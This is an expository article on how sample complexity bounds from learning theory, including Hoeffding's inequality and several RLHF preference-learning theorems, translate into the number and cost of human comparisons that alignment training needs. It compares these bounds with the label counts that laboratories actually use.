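# Sample complexity theory and the amount of human feedback alignment needs

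## What a sample complexity bound says, and what a feedback budget is

Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Learning theorists have proved theorems about that number since the 1980s, at first for tasks like sorting inputs into two classes. Some newer theorems cover learning from human preferences, where the examples are people's judgements of an AI system's outputs. Developers rely on such judgements for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, and collecting them takes time and money. The number in a theorem is not quite the number developers pay for, so they can't simply use the theorems to work out how many judgements a model will need, or how many more its successor will need.

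### Accuracy, confidence and one calculation

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new version of a chatbot to the old one. A person sees each version's answer to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. That choice is called a comparison, or preference label. The new version's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and the win rate in a sample will differ somewhat from the true win rate over all the prompts and people the developer cares about.

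Two numbers specify how good the estimate has to be. The accuracy, written ε (epsilon), is the error the developer will accept, say 5 percentage points. The failure probability, written δ (delta), is the chance that an unlucky sample gives a larger error. A δ of 5 percent means 95 percent confidence.

Wassily Hoeffding proved the inequality that ties these to the number of comparisons, n, in 1963. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it for sums of any bounded independent quantities. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the two-sided version becomes

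P(the estimate misses by ε or more) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With both ε and δ at 0.05, that is 3.69 divided by 0.005, or 738 comparisons.

Reducing the error takes many more comparisons than increasing confidence does. The required number is proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error to 2.5 points takes four times as many comparisons, 2,952, and an error of 1 point takes 18,445. With the error kept at 5 points, cutting the failure probability from 5 percent to 0.1 percent only about doubles the number, to 1,521. With very few comparisons, the inequality is what theorists call vacuous, meaning that it provides no information. At n = 100, the right-hand side is 1.21, so the bound on the chance of a miss is 121 percent, and no probability can exceed 100 percent.

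The formula so far is for estimating one fixed quantity. Learning is harder because the learner uses the sample to choose among many candidates, and with enough candidates, one of them will look good by luck. The simplest fix is to require the estimate to be accurate for every candidate at once, which replaces 2/δ in the formula with 2M/δ, where M is the number of candidates. With a million candidate rules for predicting which of two answers a person will pick, 3,501 comparisons are enough to estimate every rule's accuracy to within 5 points. The accuracy of the rule that does best on the sample is then within 10 points of the best rule's. Most sample complexity theorems for learning build on this argument but replace M with a subtler measure than the number of candidates.

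### What kind of number a bound is

The 738 is an upper bound, so that many examples are provably enough, but fewer may also be enough. Under the usual normal approximation, the requirement is about 385 when the true win rate is 50 percent and about 138 when it is 90 percent, since lopsided results vary less. The bound is higher partly because of the method of proof and partly because the inequality has to cover the hardest case.

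A lower bound is a number of examples below which every method fails on some problem of the class. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set bounds of both kinds side by side. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial which action to take in each situation. With S situations, A actions, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, one method finds a policy (a rule for choosing actions) within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, once it has on the order of

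SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples. A companion theorem shows that for any S, A and γ there is some problem on which no algorithm can manage with substantially fewer. The two bounds agree up to a logarithmic factor, so for this class the worst case is more or less settled.

Chi and colleagues also give a lower bound showing that plain Q-learning, a popular algorithm, needs more samples by a further factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. This bound applies only to Q-learning, so other methods may do better. When a system has to act while it is still learning, theorists often bound its regret instead, which is the total loss from acting on what it has learned so far rather than optimally.

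A worst-case bound depends only on the dimensions of the class, so it gives the same number for an easy problem and a hard one of equal size. *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (2022) criticises worst-case bounds for this. An instance-dependent bound scales with the difficulty of the particular problem. According to *Ask to Learn* (2026), such bounds depend on factors such as how often the learner visits each situation and how far the best action beats the others, and they can be much smaller than worst-case bounds on favourable problems.

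Suppose the developer in the chatbot example only wants to know, with 95 percent confidence, which version people prefer. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of 8 comparisons if the true win rate is 95 percent and 14,979 if it is 51 percent. But the developer doesn't know the win rate beforehand.

The rate at which error falls as n grows is distinct from the level, which is the actual n needed for a given error. Plotting expected error against sample size gives a learning curve, and much of the theory is about its shape. In *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Hanneke and Xu (2024) studied learners that pick the candidate with the fewest mistakes on the sample, when some candidate makes no mistakes. They proved that only four rates are possible: e⁻ⁿ, 1/n, log(n)/n, or arbitrarily slow.

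A bound can show how fast error falls as samples are added without showing how many samples a given error requires. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) describes problems where the error falls exponentially for each particular source of data, although the worst case over all sources falls no faster than 1/n. The constants in the exponential rate depend on the data source, and nobody knows them in advance. Even the worst-case theorems in Chi and colleagues' tutorial contain "universal constants" with no stated value, and the notation theorists use to summarise such results drops constants and often logarithms too. A developer can learn from such a bound that halving the error takes about four times as many samples, but not whether that means going from a thousand to four thousand or from a million to four million.

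### Where the comparisons go

The method that made human comparisons central to language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, breaks it into three steps:

1. Developers take a model that can only continue text and train it on questions with good answers, until it follows instructions.
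2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, usually a modified language model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score.
3. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

The third step can use any number of answers without new human labels, because the reward model scores them in place of the labellers. The labellers' judgement influences the final model through the comparisons they made in step two.

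To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. If answers i and j have rewards r_i and r_j, the chance that a person prefers i is

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73 percent, and if it is higher by 3, to 95 percent. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, because only the differences matter. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Labellers sometimes grade how strongly they prefer an answer, on an eight-point scale in some early work, but training generally uses only which answer they preferred.

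Lambert advises developers to collect comparisons on answers from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because models differ in writing style. Developers can collect labels offline, gathering them all on a fixed model's outputs before training, or online, alternating between labelling and training so that later labels cover the updated model's outputs.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. Developers also train on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and use AI models to produce many of the preference labels. A count of human labels therefore covers only part of what shapes a current model.

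### Counting a budget in labels, hours and money

A feedback budget is the amount of human judgement that a training programme uses. It can be stated in labels, hours or money, and the conversion rates between these units vary a good deal.

A feedback budget can count either judgements or the items being judged. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), which combines human labels with language-model outputs in statistical regressions, sets one budget at 500 judgements, five for each of 100 sentences. For another dataset, it sets the budget at 300 comments and includes all the existing human judgements of each one. Five judgements of one sentence provide less information about sentences in general than judgements of five different sentences, so a theorem's n, which usually assumes independent examples, may match neither the number of judgements nor the number of items.

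*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports how long 21 people took to judge 100 items each for helpfulness and another 100 each for harmlessness. A judgement took just under a minute on average, or about six minutes in total when the evaluators also explained their reasoning aloud. At those speeds, the 738 comparisons would take about 12 hours, or roughly 70 with spoken explanations.

Prices vary even more. To work out what a fixed budget buys, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, price a human label at $1.30, based on an earlier project that spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers for some 39,000 to 45,000 samples. At that price, 10,000 labels cost $13,000, while a synthetic example, in which one AI model writes the conversation and another judges it, costs one or two cents. Lambert puts a human preference label in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt. A smaller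 contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a good part of the early batches and so use fewer labels than it bought.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that trained openly available reward models, reports all three measures. Each comparison took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Some annotators were authors of the paper who worked unpaid, so the cost estimate excludes their time. In total, fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week over about nine months. At that pace, 10,000 comparisons take about a month, however much money the developer has.

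Where several kinds of label are on offer, the budget becomes a constraint on the mixture. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) sets the price of a preference at 1 and the price of a preference together with the true answer at ρ, which is greater than 1. With n_pre items of the cheaper kind and n_lab of the dearer, the developer must keep

ρ · n_lab + n_pre ≤ B

A feedback budget also needs to count training labels and test labels separately, because different theorems apply to them. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection rather than preferences, 5,000 human labels cost $416, with 3,800 available for training and 1,200 held back for testing. The 738 figure is for measuring one win rate and doesn't depend on the model's size, while the number of labels needed for training depends on how much there is to learn.

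Testing can use very few human labels. Banerjee and colleagues measure win rates on 2,048 test items, which is enough by Hoeffding's inequality to estimate a win rate to within 3 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. An AI judge picks the winners, and two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons for each task to check it. By the same inequality, 50 comparisons are enough to estimate the judge's rate of agreement with the human labels only to within 19 points.

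### From a bound to a budget

A developer can turn a sample complexity theorem for a class of problems into a feedback budget by putting in the ε and δ that alignment calls for, working out n, and multiplying by the time and price of a label. If the theorem is an upper bound, the resulting budget is enough. If it is a lower bound, any budget guaranteed to work across the whole class must be at least that large. A forecaster can run the same calculation for a model that does not exist yet. This inference from theorem to budget rests on five premises.

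1. The theorem's target is the one alignment wants. Its ε measures some particular error, such as the distance between the fitted reward and the true one, and a small value of that error has to mean that the model behaves as people intend.
2. Its assumptions roughly hold. Common ones are that labels are independent and that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes. Two more are realizability, which means that the true reward function is among those the learner can represent, and good coverage, which means that the labelled data represent the outputs the trained model will go on to produce.
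3. Its constants can be computed before anyone buys the labels. Besides the unnamed constants of the proof, these include a measure of coverage and often an effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which the data and the model vary appreciably.
4. The bound is close to what the methods in use need. An upper bound should not be far above that number, nor a lower bound far below it.
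5. Methods change little over the forecast period. A developer buying labels for next month's training run can nearly take this for granted. A forecaster needs the learning problem to stay the same as well, including the kind of question that people answer and the kind of output they judge.

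## What has been proved about learning from human comparisons

Theorists usually reduce RLHF to a one-step problem called a contextual bandit. The model gives one whole answer to a prompt, and that answer has a reward that nobody observes. People only report which of two answers they prefer. The theorems bound how far a model trained on those reports can fall short of the best possible model. They differ mostly in what they assume about the reward.

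### A linear reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a bound that several later papers build on. They assume that answer a to prompt x has reward θ*·φ(x, a), a weighted sum of d features. The feature map φ is known and fixed. In a language model it would be everything below the last layer, which leaves only the d weights in θ* to learn. Labellers choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes, and the learner takes the weights θ̂ that make the n recorded choices most probable, as developers do when they fit a reward model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

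‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

The left-hand side is an error weighted by the data. The matrix Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the comparisons, where z is the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. With λ = 0, the squared error is the mean squared mistake about reward differences in the labelled pairs, and a direction in which those pairs never differ gets no weight. A positive λ gives every direction a little weight (I is the identity matrix) but introduces the extra term λB². If the data cover every direction, λ can be zero. B is the largest length allowed for the weight vector, and C is a universal constant with no stated value.

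That leaves γ, which is

γ = 1 / (2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB))

Here L is the length of the longest feature vector, so two rewards can differ by at most 2LB. (The lemma as printed has LB in the exponents, but its proof gives 2LB.) γ is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at its flattest point within that range. The slope is 0.25 where two answers have equal rewards, 0.045 where they differ by 3, and 0.000045 where they differ by 10. Where the curve is flat, a large change in the reward difference hardly changes what people choose, so their choices contain little information about the size of the difference. Since n is multiplied by γ² in the bound, raising the largest possible difference by 1 multiplies the number of comparisons in the bound by about 7.4.

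The proof relies on the curvature of the loss that θ̂ minimises, which is at least γ in the weighted norm. Weights far from θ* therefore fit the data worse unless noise makes the loss slope down towards them. This slope is the gradient of the loss at θ*, an average of n independent terms with mean zero. Its squared size is about d/n, because each of the d directions contributes about 1/n. Dividing the gradient's size by the curvature gives the bound.

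Labellers sometimes rank K answers instead of comparing two. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, OpenAI split each ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that this also works, although fitting each ranking as a whole makes better use of large samples. In both theorems, n is the number of rankings, so splitting them into pairs doesn't increase it.

### Good estimates and bad policies

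A small weighted error doesn't guarantee a good model. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with one prompt and four answers, with true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between the first two answers and one is between the second and third. The labeller picks the worse answer in that one comparison with probability 27 percent. The fitted reward then usually ranks one of the first two answers highest, and a model that maximises it loses at least 1 compared with the fourth answer. More comparisons of the first two answers can't correct the mistake, so the average loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes. The weighted error still goes to zero, because the mistaken direction appears in only one of the n comparisons.

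The remedy is to choose the policy pessimistically. The learner considers every θ that the bound leaves possible, not just θ̂, scores each policy by its worst case over that set, and chooses the policy with the highest score. In the example, the third and fourth answers differ only in the second feature, and many comparisons show how much that feature is worth. The first two answers also depend on the feature for which there is only one label, so their worst cases are poor and the learner chooses the fourth answer. In simulations, the pessimistic policy's loss shrank as n grew from 10 to 500, while the ordinary policy's did not.

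For the pessimistic policy, the loss is at most the reward error above times a coverage factor, Λ, which measures how well the labelled differences span the features of the best policy's answers. Setting that product equal to ε gives

n of the order of Λ²(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²ε²)

A lower bound of order Λ·√(d/n) on the loss shows that no method can improve on the dependence on d, n and Λ in the worst case. But its hard examples all have B = 1, so it doesn't show that the factor 1/γ² is necessary.

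The assumption of fixed features fails for language models, because developers normally train the whole network when they fit a reward model. Zhu and colleagues extend the lemma to curved rewards, but the extension adds terms inside the square root that do not vanish as n grows. One of them is the curvature of the reward divided by γ. The bound therefore remains useful only if the departure from fixed features is small compared with γ, which is a very demanding requirement when rewards are 10 apart. When people compare whole trajectories of H steps, and a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards at each step, the exponent in γ becomes 2HLB and the departure must be smaller still.

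Pessimism over a set of neural networks is hard to compute. Zhu and colleagues see a practical substitute in the penalty that RLHF developers already apply when a model moves away from its starting point. This penalty keeps the model near answers that the data cover.

### Human judgements and environment samples

Training an agent in a game or on a robot takes both runs through the environment and human judgements of those runs. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that the number of judgements need not grow with the number of runs, as it would if people had to judge every run.

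Their method puts an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the labellers. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the judgements so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory, the interface checks whether the functions in its set nearly agree on how much better that trajectory is than a fixed reference trajectory. If they do, it returns the agreed value at no human cost. Otherwise people compare the two trajectories m times, the interface converts the win rate into a reward difference, and it discards the functions that no longer fit. The total number of judgements is, up to logarithms,

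d_E² / (γ²g²)

where γ is again the smallest slope of the choice curve and g is the error in rewards that the algorithm tolerates while still getting within ε of the best policy. The eluder dimension, d_E, is roughly the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which each one can still surprise a learner who has seen the others. For linear rewards it is about d.

The number of judgements in that expression doesn't grow with the number of runs, but it can still be larger. For an environment with S states, A actions and H steps, Wang and colleagues' example needs about H³SA/ε² runs and H²S²A²/(γ²ε²) judgements. Since γ is at most 0.25, the bound on judgements is larger unless H exceeds 16SA.

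The theorem requires a known choice curve with no flat stretches, and two lemmas show that this requirement can't simply be dropped. If the learner doesn't know which of two candidate curves is right, even unlimited data may not show which policy is best. The same is true if people always choose the better trajectory. Perfectly reliable choices reveal the order of three outcomes but not whether the middle one is better than a coin toss between the other two, so some inconsistency in people's choices is useful.

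For language models, the curve is a guess. The m repeated comparisons must also be independent, which is doubtful if one labeller makes them all. The algorithm tolerates errors up to g, which is of order ε/H in the tabular example, but the proof requires the true reward to stay in the interface's set. It therefore doesn't cover a reward just outside the class unless the set is widened to allow for it.

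### General rewards and coverage of whole answers

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) replaces the linear reward with any class of functions, including functions that score a trajectory as a whole. As before, the method fits a reward by maximum likelihood, keeps all the rewards that fit nearly as well, and chooses the policy with the best worst case over those rewards. For a class of N functions, n grows with log N, with 1/ε², and with the square of a coverage coefficient C. The logarithm arises for the same reason as in the calculation with a million candidate rules. For an infinite class, N becomes the number of functions needed to approximate all the rest. C is squared because it multiplies the reward error, which falls as 1/√n.

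C compares how often the target policy produces something with how often the data contain it. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that, by Zhan and colleagues' lower bounds, learning from comparisons requires coverage of entire trajectories, whereas ordinary offline reinforcement learning can work with coverage of single steps. The difference is very large for long outputs. If the trained model gives each of 200 tokens in an answer 1.1 times the probability that the model that produced the data gave it, the ratio is 1.1 for each step and about 190 million for the whole answer.

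*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) avoids this with a guarantee for preference data that depends on coverage of the states and actions along the best policy, rather than coverage of trajectories. The two results seem to differ in the rewards they allow. Zhan and colleagues let the reward depend on the whole trajectory in any way, while the newer work belongs to a line of research that recovers a reward for each step. According to the newer paper, learning may be intractable when the objective is a nonlinear function of the trajectory. People's judgements of a proof or a program look more like this difficult case, since one wrong line can invalidate the whole thing, so it would be optimistic to assume the smaller coefficient for language models.

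The guarantees of Zhu and colleagues and of Zhan and colleagues both hold against any target policy that the data cover, so some gaps in coverage only weaken them. If the best policy occasionally gives an answer that the data lack, the developer can compare the learned policy with the best policy that avoids such answers, and the guarantee weakens only by the reward those answers would have added. If good answers of some kind are missing from the data entirely, neither result guarantees anything about them.

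### A penalty for leaving the reference model

The usual RLHF objective is the reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before RLHF. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) proved in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that with this objective, n can grow as 1/ε instead of 1/ε² once ε is small enough, so halving the error takes twice as many comparisons rather than four times as many.

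Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer. A slight error in the rewards can switch it to another answer, and the loss is then of the same order as the error. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales, so a slight error shifts the probabilities only slightly. Near the optimum, the loss is at most about 1/β times the squared reward error, which falls as 1/n with n comparisons, so the loss does too.

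"Small enough" has a fairly precise meaning. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) restates the accompanying lower bound, which in this notation is of the order of

min( log N / (βε), log N / ε² )

The fast rate therefore applies once ε is below β. Zhao and colleagues also show that if the reference model has sufficient coverage and people label in two stages, the coverage coefficient is added to the main term instead of multiplying it.

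Pessimism turns out to be unnecessary for this rate. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, start from the fact that, with rewards between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal gives each answer between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability. No candidate can stray far from data collected on the reference model, which is what went wrong in the four-answer example. Their offline theorem needs

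n ≥ 6 · (1/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε

and for once the constants are explicit. The exponential is the price of skipping pessimism. It is about 20 at β = 1, the value in Wu and colleagues' simulations, and 1.3 billion at β = 0.1. They prove a 1/ε rate without the Bradley-Terry model as well, for preferences that may be circular, with the goal changed to a policy that no other policy beats in the penalised game. So the fast rate doesn't depend on people having a consistent reward in mind. It does still depend on a realizable class, and neither theorem says what happens if the truth lies slightly outside it.

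The fast rate is a smaller gain than it appears, because ε measures the shortfall in reward minus penalty. A developer who cares about the reward itself must also count the reward lost because of the penalty, which can be as much as β times the KL divergence between the best unpenalised policy and the reference. Keeping that loss below ε requires β to be proportional to ε, which brings 1/(βε) back to order 1/ε². The penalty therefore reduces the amount of data needed only to the extent that the developer wants the policy to stay near the reference model.

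### RLHF against direct preference optimization

The same trade-off runs through the comparison by Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*. They take a linear reward with d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. Leaving out coverage and constants, the loss in true reward is of order

RLHF: β·KL + √(d_R/n)

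Direct preference optimization: β·KL + d_P/(βn)

The second term in the RLHF bound comes from a lemma by Zhu and colleagues. Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, so its bound depends on the size of the policy class. The proof treats the fit as logistic regression on the policy's own features.

With β fixed, the second method's statistical error falls faster, as 1/n, but the β·KL term stays. Reducing β shrinks that term but increases the statistical error. Nika and colleagues' best choice is β proportional to √(d_P/n), which gives a total error of order √(d_P/n), the same rate in n as RLHF. The remaining difference is between d_R and d_P, and RLHF has the advantage when judging answers is simpler than producing them.

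Nika and colleagues note that n is usually below d for large language models, and that RLHF has the smaller bound in that case. But they also assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the loss cannot exceed 1, while √(d/n) exceeds 1 whenever n is below d. Unless the omitted constants are small, both bounds are vacuous there. The theorem for direct preference optimization also requires n to exceed a threshold that depends on the data, which further weakens the comparison for small samples.

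Their treatment of realizability is more useful. Suppose the true reward is within ε_app of some linear reward on every prompt and answer. RLHF's loss then rises by at most 2ε_app, so a small violation of realizability adds only a small loss, though more labels cannot remove it. But because ε_app must cover every prompt and answer, a reward model that is accurate on ordinary text and badly wrong on a few strange strings has a large ε_app. Direct preference optimization can shrink the extra term by reducing β as n grows, but only under the assumption that the policy class contains an optimal penalised policy, which is a realizability requirement on the policy instead of the reward.

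### When preferences are clear

All of these bounds cover the worst case, in which the best answer barely beats the next. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, ask what happens when it usually wins clearly. Their margin condition limits the share of prompts on which the best answer's win rate over an alternative is within t of 50 percent. That share may be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)), where α lies between 0 and 1 and larger values mean clearer preferences. They then prove

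regret ≤ c · (mean squared reward error)^(1/(3−2α))

where regret is the average loss from taking the top-scoring answer. At α near 1 the exponent is nearly 1, and without the condition it is 1/3. The improvement is real but smaller than this suggests. Picking the wrong answer can't cost more than the errors in the two answers' rewards combined, and that gives an exponent of 1/2 with no margin condition. The theorem only improves on this simple argument when α is above one half.

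Luo and colleagues assume only that the reward is smooth, not that it is linear or realizable. They let the neural network grow with the data so that it can approximate any smooth reward. In the proof, they split the error into a part from the finite sample and a part from the network's limited capacity, then choose the network size that balances the two. The number of comparisons needed rises steeply with the input dimension, d, which is 10 in their simulations. At that dimension, for a reward with smoothness 1, which roughly means that it can't change faster than a fixed rate, halving the regret takes about 4,000 times as many comparisons when α is near 1, and about 17 million times as many under the square-root argument. No one could use such a rate for text unless the text's effective dimension were very small.

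Clear preferences also make the bound's constant larger. For the Bradley-Terry model, the constant contains 1/γ, and γ shrinks as the reward gap between answers grows. Large gaps make it easier to tell which answer is best but harder to tell by how much. The first effect was the visible one in the simulations, where regret rose and became more variable when Luo and colleagues replaced between 10 and 80 percent of the preferences with near coin-flips.

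Two of the theorem's assumptions fail for a language model. The theorem needs a finite list of answers, linked by enough comparisons, and a model can produce more answers than anyone could list. The margin condition also fails, because a light paraphrase of the best answer will win about half of its comparisons with that answer on every prompt. The paraphrase is just as good an answer, so grouping equivalent answers would repair the condition, if someone could define the groups. A few close calls between answers that really differ do less harm, because they lower α and the guarantee weakens gradually.

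*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) needs no particular margin exponent. For any threshold t, the share of pairs that the fitted reward ranks correctly is at least the share whose true rewards differ by t or more, minus a term proportional to

complexity / (t² · connectivity)

The complexity term depends on the reward class and the sample size, and connectivity measures how well the comparisons link the items. A developer can choose the value of t that gives the best result. The guarantee applies to pairs drawn from a fixed distribution, so it is closer to a reward model's test accuracy than to the quality of a model trained against that reward model.

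### Where the theorems agree and where they part

The table gives each bound solved for n, which makes the bounds easier to compare. It omits constants and logarithms throughout. It also omits the factors for reward range for Zhan and colleagues and for Nika and colleagues, and coverage for Nika and colleagues. In the last row, k is the smoothness of the reward.

| Result | Comparisons needed | What ε measures |
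|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, with pessimism | Λ²d / (γ²ε²) | loss in true reward |
| Wang and colleagues | d_E² / (γ²g²) | loss in true reward over an episode, through g |
| Zhan and colleagues | C² log N / ε² | loss in true reward |
| Wu and colleagues, offline | C·e^(2/β) log N / (βε) | loss in reward minus penalty |
| Nika and colleagues, RLHF | d_R / ε² | loss in true reward, beyond the β·KL term |
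| Nika and colleagues, direct preference optimization with β tuned | d_P / ε² | loss in true reward |
| Luo and colleagues | (1/ε)^((3−2α)(d+2k)/k) | loss in true reward |

Every row includes a measure of how much there is to learn (d, d_E or log N). The offline results also require coverage, and the lower bounds show that both are necessary in the worst case. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) adds a lower bound in terms of coverage and dimension for every purely offline preference method. It also describes earlier proofs that even an online learner may need roughly as many samples as the coverage coefficient, which can be exponential in 1/β. In the bad case, the reference model almost never produces the best answer, so the learner never sees it.

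How the range of rewards affects the amount of data needed is more contested. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that bounds for an earlier family of online algorithms grow exponentially with the largest reward, R_max, and become vacuous even at moderate values. Language models do reach such values, since one answer is often so much better than another that nearly everyone prefers it. The paper gives an algorithm that avoids the exponential growth, refuting a conjecture by some theorists that it was unavoidable. This result seems compatible with the lower bounds for online learners, because their hard case involves a best answer that the reference model rarely produces. The difficulty there comes from poor coverage rather than from choice curves that flatten when rewards differ widely.

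Later online work, including *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), bounds preference regret, which measures losses in the probability of being preferred instead of in reward. This removes the exponential dependence on reward range partly by changing what is measured. An answer worse by 10 units of reward counts almost the same as one worse by 20, although the second could matter far more for safety. Reward range still matters for methods that choose which pairs to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a near-optimal label count for these methods, but only up to a constant that depends on how large reward differences can be.

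The bounds differ most in the exponent of 1/ε, which ranges from 1 under a penalty to more than 10 for a smooth reward in ten dimensions. The exponent depends on each theorem's assumptions about the reward and its definition of loss, so a developer would have to settle both before choosing a row of the table to calculate from.

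## The amounts the bounds imply and the amounts laboratories have used

The linear bound from Zhu and colleagues is the easiest in the table to convert into a number of comparisons, because it needs little more than a dimension, a reward range and a target error. With typical inputs for a mid-sized language model, it gives 37 million comparisons or more. The projects described below collected between 700 human judgements for a single task and roughly 100,000 in all, counting each ranking as one judgement. Much of the gap between the bound and these figures comes from choices made in the calculation. The rest is hard to interpret, because the theorem bounds a different quantity from those the laboratories measure.

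### Putting numbers into the linear bound

Dropping the regularisation term and solving the bound for n gives

n = C² · (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²ε²)

ε is roughly the typical error in the reward difference between two labelled answers. The figures below set the unstated constant C to 1, and a C of 3 would multiply them all by 9. They use a dimension d of 4,096, a common width for the last layer of a model with several billion parameters, and 95 percent confidence, which adds only 3 to d. With an error of 0.1, the reward model would predict that a person chooses one of two equally good answers 52.5 percent of the time instead of 50.

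The slope γ is 0.105 when rewards run from −1 to 1, so that they differ by at most 2. When rewards run from −2 to 2, γ is 0.018, which takes 35 times as many comparisons. The exponents in the lemma are misprinted, and using them as printed would wrongly give 0.105 for this wider range too.

| Dimension | Largest reward difference | Error | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 million |
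| 4,096 | 2 | 0.1 | 37 million |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1 | 1.3 billion |
| 4,096 | 5 | 0.1 | 9.3 billion |
| 9 billion | 2 | 0.1 | 82 trillion |

A maximum difference of 2 is too small for most real data, because the worst answer in the dataset would beat the best in 12 percent of comparisons. With a maximum of 5, the worst answer would win 0.7 percent of the time, which is more believable if some answers are correct and others are gibberish. Raising the maximum from 2 to 5 alone multiplies the number of comparisons by 250. At a dollar a label, the cost rises from $37 million to $9.3 billion.

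The number grows so quickly because the proof treats every pair as if it lay where the choice curve is flattest, although most pairs lie where it is steeper. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts and found that researchers agreed with each other on 73 percent of comparisons. If every pair had the same reward difference, and people chose independently as the Bradley-Terry model describes, that rate would imply a difference of about 1.65 and a slope of 0.135. An analysis based on typical slopes would probably still give a number in the tens of millions even if a few pairs had reward differences of 5.

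The 82 trillion figure doesn't follow from the theorem, because the theorem requires fixed features and the figure counts every parameter of a network whose layers are all trained. Zhu and colleagues extend the theorem to nonlinear rewards, but their extension leaves an error that no number of labels can remove.

### Effective dimension

Even 4,096 may overstate how much there is to learn. In Zhu and colleagues' proof, d appears only as a ceiling on the sum

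d_eff = Σᵢ sᵢ / (sᵢ + λ)

where sᵢ is the average squared difference between paired answers along direction i. A direction in which the answers differ a lot, relative to λ, adds almost 1 to the sum. One in which they hardly differ adds almost nothing. This sum is the effective dimension.

Using the sum instead of d gives a limit that doesn't depend on the number of features. No feature vector is longer than L, so the sᵢ add up to at most 4L². If the regularisation term λB² takes up half of the permitted squared error, the effective dimension is at most 8(LB)²/ε². For a largest reward difference of 2 and an error of 0.1, this limit is 800, and the bound is about 15 million comparisons for any number of fixed features.

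With an error of 0.5, the effective dimension is at most 32, and the bound falls to about 25,000 comparisons, which laboratories have collected. But an error of 0.5 is crude, because it can turn an even choice into a 62 percent prediction. Increasing the largest reward difference to 5 also raises the bound back to about 37 million comparisons.

Removing the number of features from the bound also makes it grow faster as the error ε shrinks. It grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many comparisons instead of four times as many. A developer would also have to know B, an upper bound on the length of the true reward's weight vector, before buying any labels.

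The true effective dimension of preference data could be well below these ceilings. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and answers usually lie on a low-dimensional surface, but they don't measure it. Stiennon and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. Doubling the model's size therefore helped about as much as tripling the number of comparisons would have.

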